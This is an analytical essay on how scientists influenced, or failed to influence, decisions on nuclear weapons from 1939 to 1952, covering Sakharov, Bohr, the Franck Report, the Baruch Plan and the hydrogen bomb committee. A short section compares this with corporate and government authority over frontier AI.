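# Scientists' influence on decisions about dangerous technologies, and whether institutional checks outweigh individual leaders

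## What it means to influence, to advise and to check

Scientists who build or understand a dangerous technology have often tried to influence how governments and companies use it. Physicists did so with nuclear weapons from the 1940s on, biologists later did so with research on pathogens, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers are doing so now. Many of these attempts failed, and historians and political scientists disagree about how much difference the others made. They also disagree about whether final decisions should rest with a leader of good judgement who can act freely or with one whom rules and outside bodies can stop. This second question has become more pressing with the prospect of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution.

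In July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called a meeting at the Kremlin to announce that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear tests after a pause that had begun in 1958. Andrei Sakharov, who designed hydrogen bombs for him, attended. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* reports that Sakharov alone objected openly, arguing that new tests would yield little technically and would damage international security. Khrushchev was furious and replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. *Not just Oppenheimer* (2024), by the physicist Frank von Hippel, notes that these words come from Sakharov's own recollection. Sakharov went back to work, and on 30 October a 50-megaton bomb built under his direction exploded over the Arctic. A few years earlier he had calculated that the radioactive carbon from a one-megaton "clean" hydrogen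 bomb would kill about 6,600 people worldwide over 8,000 years, a rate that implies roughly 330,000 deaths from 50 megatons.

### The terms

The decision-maker is the person or body whose order settles the matter, as Khrushchev's did at that meeting. This is not always the most senior person involved. Harry Truman gave no written approval of the order to bomb Hiroshima, though he usually gets the credit or blame for the decision. The Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, formally approved the order on 25 July 1945. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb programme (the Manhattan Project) and wrote the order, later described Truman's part as "one of noninterference". For this reason, *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, on the history website The President and the Bomb, treats the president's role in the bombing as peripheral.

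Access is the chance to present a view to a decision-maker, who has no duty to act on it. Sakharov had access in 1961. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had it in 1944, when he met Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to warn them of a nuclear arms race, but he did not change either government's course.

Advice is a formal kind of access, in which the decision-maker has asked for a view or appointed people to give one, as with a standing advisory board. Advisers can expect a hearing, but the decision-maker can ignore their recommendations. President Lyndon Johnson ignored his science advisers' recommendations in 1967, when he decided to deploy defences against ballistic missiles. They had argued, von Hippel writes, that an opponent could easily counter the system and that the Soviet Union would respond by building more nuclear weapons.

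Scientists influence a decision if it would have been different without their intervention. Johnson's advisers had a formal role but no influence on that order. Someone with no appointment or invitation may still change a leader's mind through the newspapers or the legislature.

Independence is the degree to which advisers or overseers can disagree without losing their posts, funds or access to information. Sakharov had more of it in 1961 than one might expect of a Soviet weapons designer. He contradicted the head of government in front of his colleagues and kept his job. He lost that independence in July 1968, when the authorities declared him politically unreliable and removed him from classified work, according to the biographical site sakharov.space. Independence lets an adviser be candid, but it does not ensure that anyone acts on the advice, as the 1961 meeting showed.

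A check is a rule or body, outside the leader's control, that can block or reverse the leader's decision. The President and the Bomb describes the successive versions of an Anglo-American arrangement that passed through several of these categories in seven years. The Quebec Agreement of 1943 was a check, because it barred the United States from using an atomic bomb against a third country without British consent. By early 1946 the two governments had weakened this to "prior consultation", which gave London a hearing but no veto. In December 1950 Truman told the British prime minister only that he wished to keep him informed of developments that might lead to the bomb's use. The allies kept talking throughout, so a British official who looked only at how often they talked might have missed the change.

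The same distinction applies to oversight bodies, which have a right to inspect a programme. Inspection is a check only if the inspectors, or someone they report to, can stop the work.

### A test for influence

People who took part in a decision tend to overstate their share in it, and their admirers do so even more. A claim that scientists influenced a decision holds up only if they wanted something the decision-maker did not already intend, the decision moved toward what they wanted, and no other cause would have been enough to bring it about. Other causes may still have contributed. A physicist had influence if his argument and a diplomatic crisis were both necessary, but not if the crisis alone would have led to the same decision.

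Sakharov's later efforts show how the conditions work. In September 1962 two rival Soviet weapons laboratories had reached nearly identical designs, and each wanted a test. Sakharov thought one of the tests was pointless and its fallout criminal, and he tried to stop the second. According to sakharov.space's *Responsibility of the Scientist*, officials secretly moved its date forward so that he could not interfere. His aim clearly differed from theirs, so the claim meets the first condition, but it fails the second condition.

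The following year is harder to judge. In August 1963 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The American Institute of Physics and sakharov.space credit Sakharov with persuading the Soviet leadership to accept this limited ban when talks on a total ban had stalled because underground explosions were hard to monitor. That would satisfy the first two conditions, but several other possible causes make the third uncertain. The United States had proposed the limited ban, and the Cuban Missile Crisis had come a few months earlier. Fallout had been a political issue since 1954, when an American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and its crew, and the American chemist Linus Pauling and his allies had collected 11,000 scientists' signatures against atmospheric testing. Sakharov plausibly helped, and he was proud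 of his contribution. But much of the case for a decisive role rests on his own memoirs, and nothing in these accounts rules out that Khrushchev would have signed without him.

The first condition guards against the common error of mistaking agreement for influence. In the summer of 1961 Khrushchev told the American negotiator John McCloy that Soviet scientists had proposed a 100-megaton bomb and wanted test explosions for it. The scientists got their tests, but by Sakharov's account Khrushchev himself thought the tests necessary to deter American nuclear threats. His order to test therefore does not establish that the scientists' request influenced him.

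In *Blind to Reality* (1962), William Davidon objected to the political scientist Robert Gilpin's description of American scientists as "full partners" in making nuclear policy. Davidon wrote that by picking out only the dogs that bark at the right time, one could prove "that barking produces the sun rise". He accepted that scientists took part, but said other people decided which scientists to listen to and when. His review is hostile and accuses Gilpin of worse than faulty inference, but his logic on this point is sound regardless of the rest.

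The opposite error is to miss influence because it came early. A person who draws up the list of options can settle a matter before the decision-maker sees it. In his journal for 25 July 1945, Truman wrote that the target of the atomic bomb would be "a purely military one". The historian Alex Wellerstein argues in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that Truman really believed this, though he says most scholars disagree. Truman had agreed with Stimson to spare Kyoto, and seems to have thought that the remaining choice was between a city and a military site. A review of the book in The Cipher Brief calls this "deciding without actually choosing". If Wellerstein is right, the planners who compiled the target list had a great deal of influence, but a historian who studied only the president's assent would miss it because he and the planners never argued.

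The wording of a question can have the same effect. In 1945 a committee under Stimson asked four senior physicists whether a demonstration of the bomb could be as effective as attacks on cities in making Japan surrender. They replied that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Von Hippel objects that the question left out what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack. That was the main concern in the Franck Report, a warning that scientists in Chicago had just sent to Washington.

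Influence through ideas is slower still and leaves fewer traces. No leader had seen a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so their expectations of one had to come from theory. *The emergence of cooperation*, an article that Cambridge University Press put online in 2009, attributes much of that theory to an American expert community, a network of specialists who share beliefs about a problem and its remedy and carry them into policy. The first condition is hard to apply here because the specialists had helped to form the intentions against which their influence would be measured. The solution is to apply the test earlier, when someone compiled the list, worded the question or taught the theory, and ask what the leader would otherwise have considered. Evidence from that stage is usually thin, so a finding of "no influence" calls for some care.

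### Three schools of nuclear scientists

The test also requires care about who "the scientists" were. American atomic scientists broadly favoured international control of atomic energy at the end of the Second World War, according to Kirkus Reviews' short notice of Gilpin's *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1962). Within five years they had split. Gilpin sorted them into three schools, which a Federation of American Scientists essay with the same title as his book describes at some length.

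- The control school held that only an international agreement, with effective inspection and enforcement, could prevent a nuclear arms race. Pauling and the physicist Philip Morrison belonged to it. Its hopes centred on the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946. The Soviet Union opposed the plan, since it would have left the Americans with the only bombs.
- The finite containment school accepted that the United States needed nuclear weapons to hold back the Soviet Union, wanted a limit on how many and how powerful, and kept looking for an agreement in the meantime. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the design of the first bombs, was its leading figure, and the physicist Hans Bethe later joined him.
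- The infinite containment school saw no point in such limits. Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence argued that control would work only in a completely open world, and that the arms race would continue until the two powers had settled their political differences.

Oppenheimer straddled the first two. In a speech in September 1947 he praised the "soundness" of the control proposals but also said that the basis for them was disappearing. The sharper break came in 1949 and 1950, over whether to build the hydrogen bomb.

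Much of the quarrel was about politics rather than physics. By 1960 scientists on both sides accepted that a country could hide a small underground explosion from the detectors of the day by setting it off in a large cavity, which would muffle it. Bethe still favoured a test ban because he doubted that the Soviet Union would bother to negotiate a treaty only to violate it. Teller opposed one because he was unwilling to rely on Russian truthfulness for American security. Herman Wolk, a historian at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, described the exchange in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (1962) and concluded that each man's position rested on a political judgement. Gilpin argued more generally, and Robert Levine agreed in *Mixing Science with Politics*, that an expert who recommends a policy speaks partly as an expert and partly as a well-informed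 citizen, and that both he and the decision-maker ought to know it.

The three schools are only a rough guide. Davidon complained that the "control" school lumped together people as different as Pauling and Leo Szilard, along with whole organisations, so that Gilpin could dismiss them without analysis. Wolk pointed out that Szilard and Teller, who agreed on very little, both expected mutual deterrence to fail. Even Levine, who admired the book, thought Gilpin leaned towards Teller's side on the test ban without saying so.

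Still, divisions among scientists make influence harder to establish, because a leader can pick the school that already agrees with him. *Containing science*, a history of scientists' opposition to nuclear weapons during the Cold War, describes officials doing this deliberately. When scientists gave technical reasons for disarmament, the government promoted other scientists who had technical reasons against it. In such cases some scientists get their way whatever the leader decides, so a claim of influence has to name the group. The claim is weak if the leader already had a preference and a rival group with equal standing was asking for the opposite.

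### Who holds the authority

From August 1945, the president held authority over American nuclear weapons. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Army's Chief of Staff wrote that the next bomb was not to be dropped on Japan "without express authority from the President". The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 limited the generals' control by giving custody of the weapons to a civilian commission, which would release them to the armed forces at the president's direction. Under a National Security Council paper of September 1948, only the president could decide to use them. The President and the Bomb stresses that nobody else had a veto, so civilian custody did not limit the president's power to use the weapons.

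Authority over frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, lies mostly with the executives and boards of the private companies that train them. A columnist in Mint in October 2026 called this private control the crucial difference from the Manhattan Project, which the government started, paid for and ran. The government still has only a small role in AI. Six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits on 29 September 2026, but it creates no enforceable federal requirements, IANS reported in *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap as reliance on tech firms grows*. The companies have since promised to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and to convene an independent committee by 31 January 2027, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) on the Czech news site iDNES.cz. An auditor hired by a company only advises it, unless the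 auditor also has the power to block a release.

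## Access without authority: the atomic scientists, 1939 to 1946

Between 1939 and 1946, physicists tried several times to steer American policy on the atomic bomb. They first urged the government to build one, and later asked it to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb, not to use it in a surprise attack on Japan, and to hand the technology to an international body. They often had access to senior officials, and sometimes to the president, but their influence varied a good deal. The most famous attempt, Albert Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, had less effect than its reputation suggests.

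### The letter of 1939 and the British report of 1941

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin in 1933, was the first to think of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. When a German chemist discovered in December 1938 that neutrons could split uranium, Szilard saw that a bomb might be possible and feared that the Nazis would build it. In August 1939 he wrote a warning to Roosevelt, and Einstein signed it because his name carried more weight. According to Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021), Alexander Sachs, a friend of the president, took the letter to the White House late that year and explained it to Roosevelt. Roosevelt told an aide to start a programme, though he may never have read the letter himself.

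The programme was a committee under Lyman Briggs, who had spent 40 years in the federal research bureaucracy. It authorised $6,000 for experiments and took months to pay the money out. One of its army members told Szilard that it took two wars to know whether a weapon was any good, and that troop morale won wars anyway. Szilard had also suggested that the president appoint a go-between for the government and the physicists, evidently with himself in mind, but nothing came of it.

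In Britain the work went faster. Early in 1940 two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, estimated that a bomb would need only a pound or two of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium best suited to an explosion. A French estimate the year before was many tons. Their memorandum led the British government to set up a scientific committee, code-named MAUD, which reported in July 1941 that about 10 kilograms would explode with the force of some 3,600 tons of TNT. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) considers the committee's estimate of the explosion close enough for practical planning. But the committee greatly underestimated the cost, putting a plant at $20 million when the American plants cost more than 40 times as much.

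Briggs received a copy and filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist on the British project, flew to the United States to find out why the Americans had not responded. He took the results to Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist, and both men pressed for action in Washington.

They had to get past Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the government's wartime research agency and distrusted advice that came outside official channels. Bush recalled telling Lawrence "flatly that I was running the show". He asked the National Academy of Sciences for a report, and when it largely supported Lawrence, he commissioned a second report on the first. He disregarded an unofficial copy of the British findings and went to Roosevelt only after the British had sent their report officially. In one meeting in the autumn of 1941, he secured approval and secret funds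 for a much larger effort.

This order of events suggests that the MAUD report, more than the 1939 letter, started the full programme. Bush had heard the argument from Lawrence and the Academy without acting on it, but he acted once the British report reached him through the proper channel. The letter did have influence, since Roosevelt seems to have had no plans for uranium before Sachs arrived, but it led only to a slow committee and some money for early experiments. Ord still gives Szilard the largest role in getting the government involved at all, but notes that the United States spent $15 million in the three years before it made a major commitment and $1.8 billion in the three years after.

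It is harder to say whether the Americans would have gone ahead without the MAUD report. The Academy's reviewers were already growing more favourable, so a full programme might well have begun some months later. Even so, scientists' work brought the start forward. Frisch and Peierls had changed the estimate on which the project depended, and Oliphant, who held no American post, had got people in the United States to pay attention to it.

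At the meeting with Bush, Roosevelt also decided who would make policy. He kept decisions on the bomb's use for himself, in consultation with the vice president, the Secretary of War, the Army's Chief of Staff, Bush, and Bush's deputy James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard. Bush had explained that in Britain the scientists also advised on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt rejected that arrangement, and Bush then told the atomic scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. Ord writes that Bush's diaries show he particularly wanted to silence Lawrence and the physicist Arthur Compton.

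### The fear of a German bomb

Most scientists who joined the project early believed they were in a close race with Germany. Frisch and Peierls had written that no shelter would protect people from an atomic bomb, and that the best defence was the threat to reply with another. Frisch later explained that the idea was fairly obvious, so some German scientists had very probably had it too.

The atomic scientists were wrong about how close the race was, though their belief was reasonable given what they knew. The German war office began a secret nuclear project in 1939, and by July 1940 German physicists understood that a reactor could produce plutonium for a bomb. In April 1942 they measured a net gain of neutrons in an experimental reactor, about three months before the Americans did. Then the work stalled. The physicists did not press for a large expansion, an accident damaged their prototype,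 and the government lowered the project's priority. They never achieved a self-sustaining reaction, and they seem not to have worked out how a uranium bomb would function. Secretly recorded conversations, described in StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Mark Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), show that a group of them were incredulous when their British captors told them about Hiroshima in August 1945.

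Ord still thinks the threat was serious, noting that Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States did on the Manhattan Project, which answers the charge that the scientists were foolish. But the mistake affected their later position. Fear of Germany gave them an argument that suited a president preparing for war, and they began work without any agreement on what would happen if Germany was no longer a threat. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, the project continued, with Japan as the target. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

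Szilard had more success with fellow physicists than with officials. In 1940 he persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite badly and relied on scarce heavy water instead, so withholding the results may have set them back a great deal. But it may have made no difference, because Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite in a prominent journal and the Germans apparently did not notice.

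### Bohr and the Hyde Park agreement

By 1944 Niels Bohr was worried about what would follow the war, and he wanted the Americans and British to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it and to open talks on its control. In a memorandum for Roosevelt that July, he called for a full exchange of scientific information and some guarantee of common security. He left out how inspection would work and what would happen to existing weapons and factories.

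Bohr met Churchill in May but failed to persuade him. Roosevelt was friendly when he met Bohr in August, and told him that he agreed the Soviets should be approached and thought Churchill would come to agree too. In September the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and signed a short secret agreement that rejected Bohr's proposal, as CERN Courier recounts. They agreed to keep the project secret, continue their cooperation after the war, and have Bohr watched in case he passed information to the Russians. Churchill remarked that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

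Accounts differ on what had happened in August. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt and that Churchill then blocked the idea. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that Bohr only thought he had made an impression, and that he mainly gave Roosevelt the idea that he might be a security risk. Their reading fits better with what Roosevelt signed a month later. Ord also writes that Roosevelt sent Bohr on to Churchill, which is hard to reconcile with the dates unless some encouragement had reached Bohr indirectly before May. On either account, Bohr fails the test for influence, because the decision went against him even though Roosevelt may have agreed with him in conversation.

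A position inside the government did not help much either. That same September, Bush and Conant advised Stimson, the Secretary of War, that another country could catch up within four years. They recommended sharing scientific information and establishing international inspections, but little serious planning followed until after the war. The secrecy also protected less than the two leaders supposed, because John Cairncross, a British official who spied for the Soviet Union, had passed on a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941. Ord argues that Bohr's plan therefore risked little in hindsight, though he doesn't claim that it would have prevented the Cold War or was clearly right on the information available in 1944.

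### The Interim Committee, the Panel and the Franck Report

Roosevelt died in April 1945, just as Szilard was trying to get a memorandum to him. Szilard knew nobody close to Truman, so he got a White House appointment through some of the new president's old associates in Kansas City. When he arrived, Truman sent him to see James Byrnes, who would soon become Secretary of State. At Byrnes's home in South Carolina, Szilard argued against using the bomb on Japan, warned of an arms race, and proposed that a group of scientists advise the Cabinet directly. Byrnes later wrote that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking made an unfavorable impression". By Szilard's account, Byrnes also said that Congress would want to know what it had got for the two billion dollars spent.

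Byrnes was then Truman's representative on the Interim Committee, a secret group Stimson had set up in May to advise on the bomb and on postwar atomic policy. Its other members included Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton and several officials. According to the Nuclear Museum, it was created partly to show that the War Department had not made the decisions about the bomb alone. Four physicists from the project advised the committee as its Scientific Panel: J. Robert Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton. Bush had wanted to keep Lawrence and Arthur Compton out of policy in 1941, but they now had a formal role in it.

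On 31 May the committee concluded that the United States should try to keep its lead in nuclear weapons in case international relations worsened, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. On 1 June, at Byrnes's suggestion, it agreed to recommend dropping the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning, and on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Byrnes went straight from the meeting to brief Truman.

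Arthur Compton reported the outcome to the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, the part of the project that designed reactors. Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) describes how a group there, led by the German refugee James Franck, responded with a committee of its own. Eugene Rabinowitch did most of the writing, Szilard signed, and Franck took the result to Washington on 12 June. In the Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), to give the Franck Report its formal title, the scientists argued as follows:

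- Scientists in other countries knew the underlying physics, so the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years.
- Without effective international control, an arms race was certain to begin once the United States revealed that it had the weapon.
- A surprise attack on Japan would gain little militarily and could make that race impossible to prevent.

They proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of other nations or, if it was unwilling to do that, keep the bomb secret for as long as it could. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016) calls the report the seminal document on nuclear arms control.

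The Panel answered the Interim Committee on 16 June in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), which fairly reported that scientists disagreed. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, while others thought immediate military use would save American lives and do more to prevent future wars. The four Panel members said they were closer to the second view and could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. They also advised telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it, and inviting suggestions on how to cooperate. Finally, they disclaimed any "special competence" in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised, nearly the opposite of what Szilard had told Byrnes.

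On 21 June the committee kept to its recommendation, so the Franck Report had no influence on the bombing. The Panel had little or none either. Its advice matched the outcome, but the committee had settled on an attack without warning two weeks before the Panel wrote. The committee might have reconsidered if Oppenheimer and his colleagues had proposed a convincing demonstration, but they did not. The committee did adopt part of the Panel's advice on informing other governments. According to the Energy Department's history on OSTI, it advised Truman to mention at the coming Potsdam conference that the United States was preparing to use a new kind of weapon. That may be a small case of influence, but these records don't show whether the committee would have advised it anyway.

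### The Chicago poll and Szilard's petition

A month later Arthur Compton asked the chemist Farrington Daniels to find out what the scientists in Chicago thought. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) described taking the questions to eight section chiefs in person and having every copy returned and destroyed. About 250 people received the questions and 150 answered, according to Ptak, a bookseller who wrote about the poll. The respondents chose among five ways of using "any new weapons that may develop" in the war with Japan (quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists*).

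| Option | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Use the weapons in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing a prompt surrender at minimum cost to American forces | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a renewed chance to surrender before full use | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 26% |
| Make no military use of the weapons, either after a public demonstration or while keeping them secret (two options) | 13% together |

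So 72 percent wanted some kind of demonstration followed by another chance for Japan to surrender, and only 23 people chose the option nearest to the Interim Committee's plan. The Panel had described the range of opinion accurately, but its own view was in the minority in Chicago. But the poll covered only one laboratory, the same one that had produced the Franck Report, and about 100 of the people asked did not reply. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also vague and could mean an explosion over open country or an attack on a naval base. The vote took place in mid-July, after the committee had made its recommendation, so it is evidence of what the scientists wanted but not of any effect they had.

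Szilard was also collecting signatures for a petition to Truman. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest, who had been at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, recalled meetings about the future of atomic energy both there and in Chicago. On 17 July, the day after the first nuclear test, Szilard and 69 others signed the *Petition to the President of the United States* (1945). They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the detailed terms of surrender and still refused, and to consider the arms race that might follow.

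The petition never reached Truman, so it cannot have influenced him. Ord says that Byrnes stood in the way, though the petition's route is uncertain. He says its main result was to encourage General Groves to act against Szilard and dismiss many of the signers. When the Allies called on Japan to surrender later that month, they did not mention a new weapon.

Delivering the petition probably would not have changed much. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, sat on the Interim Committee and had far better standing than Szilard. He dissented in writing from the committee's recommendation and argued for a warning to Japan, but his dissent made no difference.

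### From the Acheson-Lilienthal Report to the Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima the scientists became public figures, and Oppenheimer was the best known of them. He made a poor impression on Truman when they met in October 1945, and Truman later called him a "cry-baby scientist" and tried to keep him away from policy. But in January 1946 Byrnes, now Secretary of State, set up a committee to work out how an international body might control atomic energy. Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, chaired it. They relied on a small group of consultants led by Oppenheimer. The others knew little or nothing about how a bomb worked, so Oppenheimer taught them the physics and then drafted most of the report.

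He and his colleagues believed that inspection alone would fail, so they proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations should own the world's uranium and carry out every activity with military uses, from mining to running the more dangerous reactors. Countries could still operate power stations. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if the arrangement broke down, no one country would be far ahead. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

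The plan relied on Oppenheimer's expertise, which gave it both strengths and errors. One part rested on his mistaken belief that the authority could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the element, so that the fuel would still produce power but would not explode. Other scientists, and Groves, soon objected, correctly, that this was impractical.

Still, this is the clearest case of influence after 1941. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the committee could not have produced such a detailed plan without a scientist, and many of the plan's ideas came from the atomic scientists' movement. But Oppenheimer did not control what happened to it next. In March 1946 Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to represent the United States in the negotiations. Baruch was given authority to make policy, and he kept the plan's outline but changed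 its terms.

Under Baruch's version, members of the UN Security Council would lose their veto on atomic matters, and violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which might include atomic attack. Private companies would do much of the mining and refining. The Soviet Union would first have to submit to a survey of its uranium resources, before the Americans gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could learn what it wanted and then withdraw having given up little.

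Acheson thought Baruch's emphasis on the Security Council veto was misplaced, because if a major power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to go to war whatever the voting rules were. The scientists disliked the changes too but had no effective response, partly because they were spending much of their time on the fight over civilian control of the American programme. The Soviet Union proposed instead to ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it.

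### Whether influence requires authority

In a 2021 report, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis argued from this history that "in order to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision-maker". In their view, prestige, access, expertise and sound reasoning are not enough. People who understand how governments make high-level decisions can improve their chances, but they still depend on whoever holds power, whose judgement can be capricious.

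Bohr is their best example, as he had all of those advantages and left Roosevelt's office thinking he had succeeded. Bush is the hardest for them to explain. He did not make the final decision in either of his great successes. In 1940 he wanted a new weapons research agency that would report directly to the president, so he won over people in the military, Congress and the administration, above all Roosevelt's close aide Harry Hopkins, and then got Roosevelt's approval in less than ten minutes. He did much the same with the bomb in 1941. Palladium attributes his record to political skill, good connections, a well-organised group of colleagues and his willingness to leave policy largely to the generals and statesmen.

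Burja and Lerangis could fairly reply that Bush had real authority over research, and that when he went beyond it in 1944 by advising on sharing information, he did about as badly as Bohr. But his failure also suggests another explanation for the whole pattern, which is that the government listened to scientists who offered it a weapon and ignored those who asked it to hold back. Oliphant, for example, had no authority in Washington but helped to get his way. If this explanation is right, what the scientists wanted may have mattered as much as their lack of authority.

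These explanations are hard to separate using one episode. The various attempts are not independent tests of the thesis, because they involved the same war, the same secrecy and many of the same officials. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that their study is in some respects a single observation. A general rule about advisers would have to hold in other cases too, and the later network of arms control specialists, which formed partly around ideas Szilard had put forward, does not fit it well.

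It is also possible that international control would have failed whoever gave the advice. Zaidi and Dafoe think its failure in 1946 was "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. Inspectors with enough freedom to reassure Washington would have seemed a mortal danger to Moscow. Stalin had fully committed to building a Soviet bomb after August 1945. Many American officials wanted to keep their country's bombs because it had too few troops to defend Europe, and they expected its monopoly to last for years. Most experts thought the Soviet Union would need only four or five years to build a bomb, according to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, and the Soviets tested one in August 1949.

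If that view is right, the Baruch Plan's failure is weak evidence about the value of authority. Oppenheimer could have been Secretary of State and still failed to reach an agreement with Stalin. The argument is weaker for Bohr's proposal, which came a year before Stalin made the bomb a priority. It does not apply to the attack on Japan, because the United States could have given a warning or a demonstration without Soviet consent. On that question the scientists in Chicago needed to persuade only a few people in their own government, but those people had made up their minds before the Franck Report arrived.

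## Formal advice overruled: the hydrogen bomb decisions, 1949 to 1952

Most of the atomic scientists of 1945 had no right to a hearing, which could explain some of their failures. The scientists who advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 had much better standing, because they sat on a committee that Congress had required by law and had access to the secret information. All eight who attended the committee's meeting agreed that the United States should not begin an all-out effort to build the weapon, but three months later Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

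### The committee and its questions

A hydrogen bomb, which the scientists called the "Super", gets much of its energy by fusing light atoms, whereas an atomic bomb splits heavy ones. Physicists had the idea in 1942. They hoped to use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, and since a designer could always add more deuterium, the size of the explosion had no natural limit. By 1944 they feared that deuterium would lose heat too quickly to ignite unless they mixed in tritium, a form of hydrogen that is very hard to make. Reactors could produce tritium, but only with neutrons that could otherwise make plutonium for atomic bombs.

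The General Advisory Committee advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the five civilians who ran the American nuclear programme. The president appointed the committee's nine members. In 1949 they included Oppenheimer as chairman, Conant, Fermi, the physicist I. I. Rabi, the chemist Glenn Seaborg and two men from industry.

The committee had supported slow research on the Super since early 1947. Galison and Bernstein (1989), in *In Any Light*, cite Edward Teller's recollection that only three senior physicists worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for a combined total of about eleven months. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, wrote a memorandum calling for a "quantum jump" in the American programme, with an effort on the Super as large as the wartime project if necessary. He took it to Senator Brien McMahon,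 chairman of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and had it passed to Truman. Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, physicists at Berkeley, started their own campaign for the Super. On 10 October they told McMahon that the Soviets might already be ahead.

Under this pressure the advisers met in Washington from 28 to 30 October. The Commission asked them whether to concentrate on atomic bombs or pursue the Super, what the Super would require in scientists, plant and money, and how many existing bombs one Super would be worth. It also asked whether it was clear that the United States would use a Super if it had one, which is not really a technical question.

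### The report of 30 October 1949

Opinion on the committee shifted quickly. On 21 October Oppenheimer had written to Conant that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon, though he thought it dangerous to rely on it. The Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, recorded in his diary that on the Saturday of the meeting Conant was flatly against the weapon on moral grounds, Fermi thought the country had to explore it, and Rabi was "completely on [the] other side" from Conant. By Sunday all eight members present opposed an all-out programme. Lilienthal believed that without Conant the committee might well have favoured one. Seaborg, who was in Europe, had written beforehand that he could not bring himself to conclude that the country should hold back.

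Oppenheimer (1949) sent Lilienthal the committee's conclusions in *General Advisory Committee's Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb*. The members supported other work on nuclear weapons. They wanted more fissionable material, atomic weapons for battlefield use, and work on "boosted" atomic bombs, which use a little fusion fuel to strengthen the blast. They gave the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, a better than even chance of success within five years if scientists worked on it imaginatively and together. But they warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked, and that the Super might cost more than atomic bombs for the same area of damage. They also wrote that nobody could confine its use to military targets.

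Six members (Conant, Oppenheimer, Rowe, Smith, DuBridge and Buckley) signed a majority statement that the United States should never produce the weapon, which might become "a weapon of genocide". They wanted this commitment to hold whatever the Soviet Union did. If the Soviets built and used a Super, they argued, the large American stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in reply. They also argued that the United States could set an example of "some limitations on the totality of war" by holding back.

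Fermi and Rabi signed a minority statement that condemned the Super in even stronger language, as "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but attached a condition. They wanted the president to call the programme wrong on ethical grounds and invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop such weapons. They thought the United States would very probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors. They left open what the United States should do if the Soviet Union refused to join, and the Commission understood them to mean that it would then be free to build the weapon.

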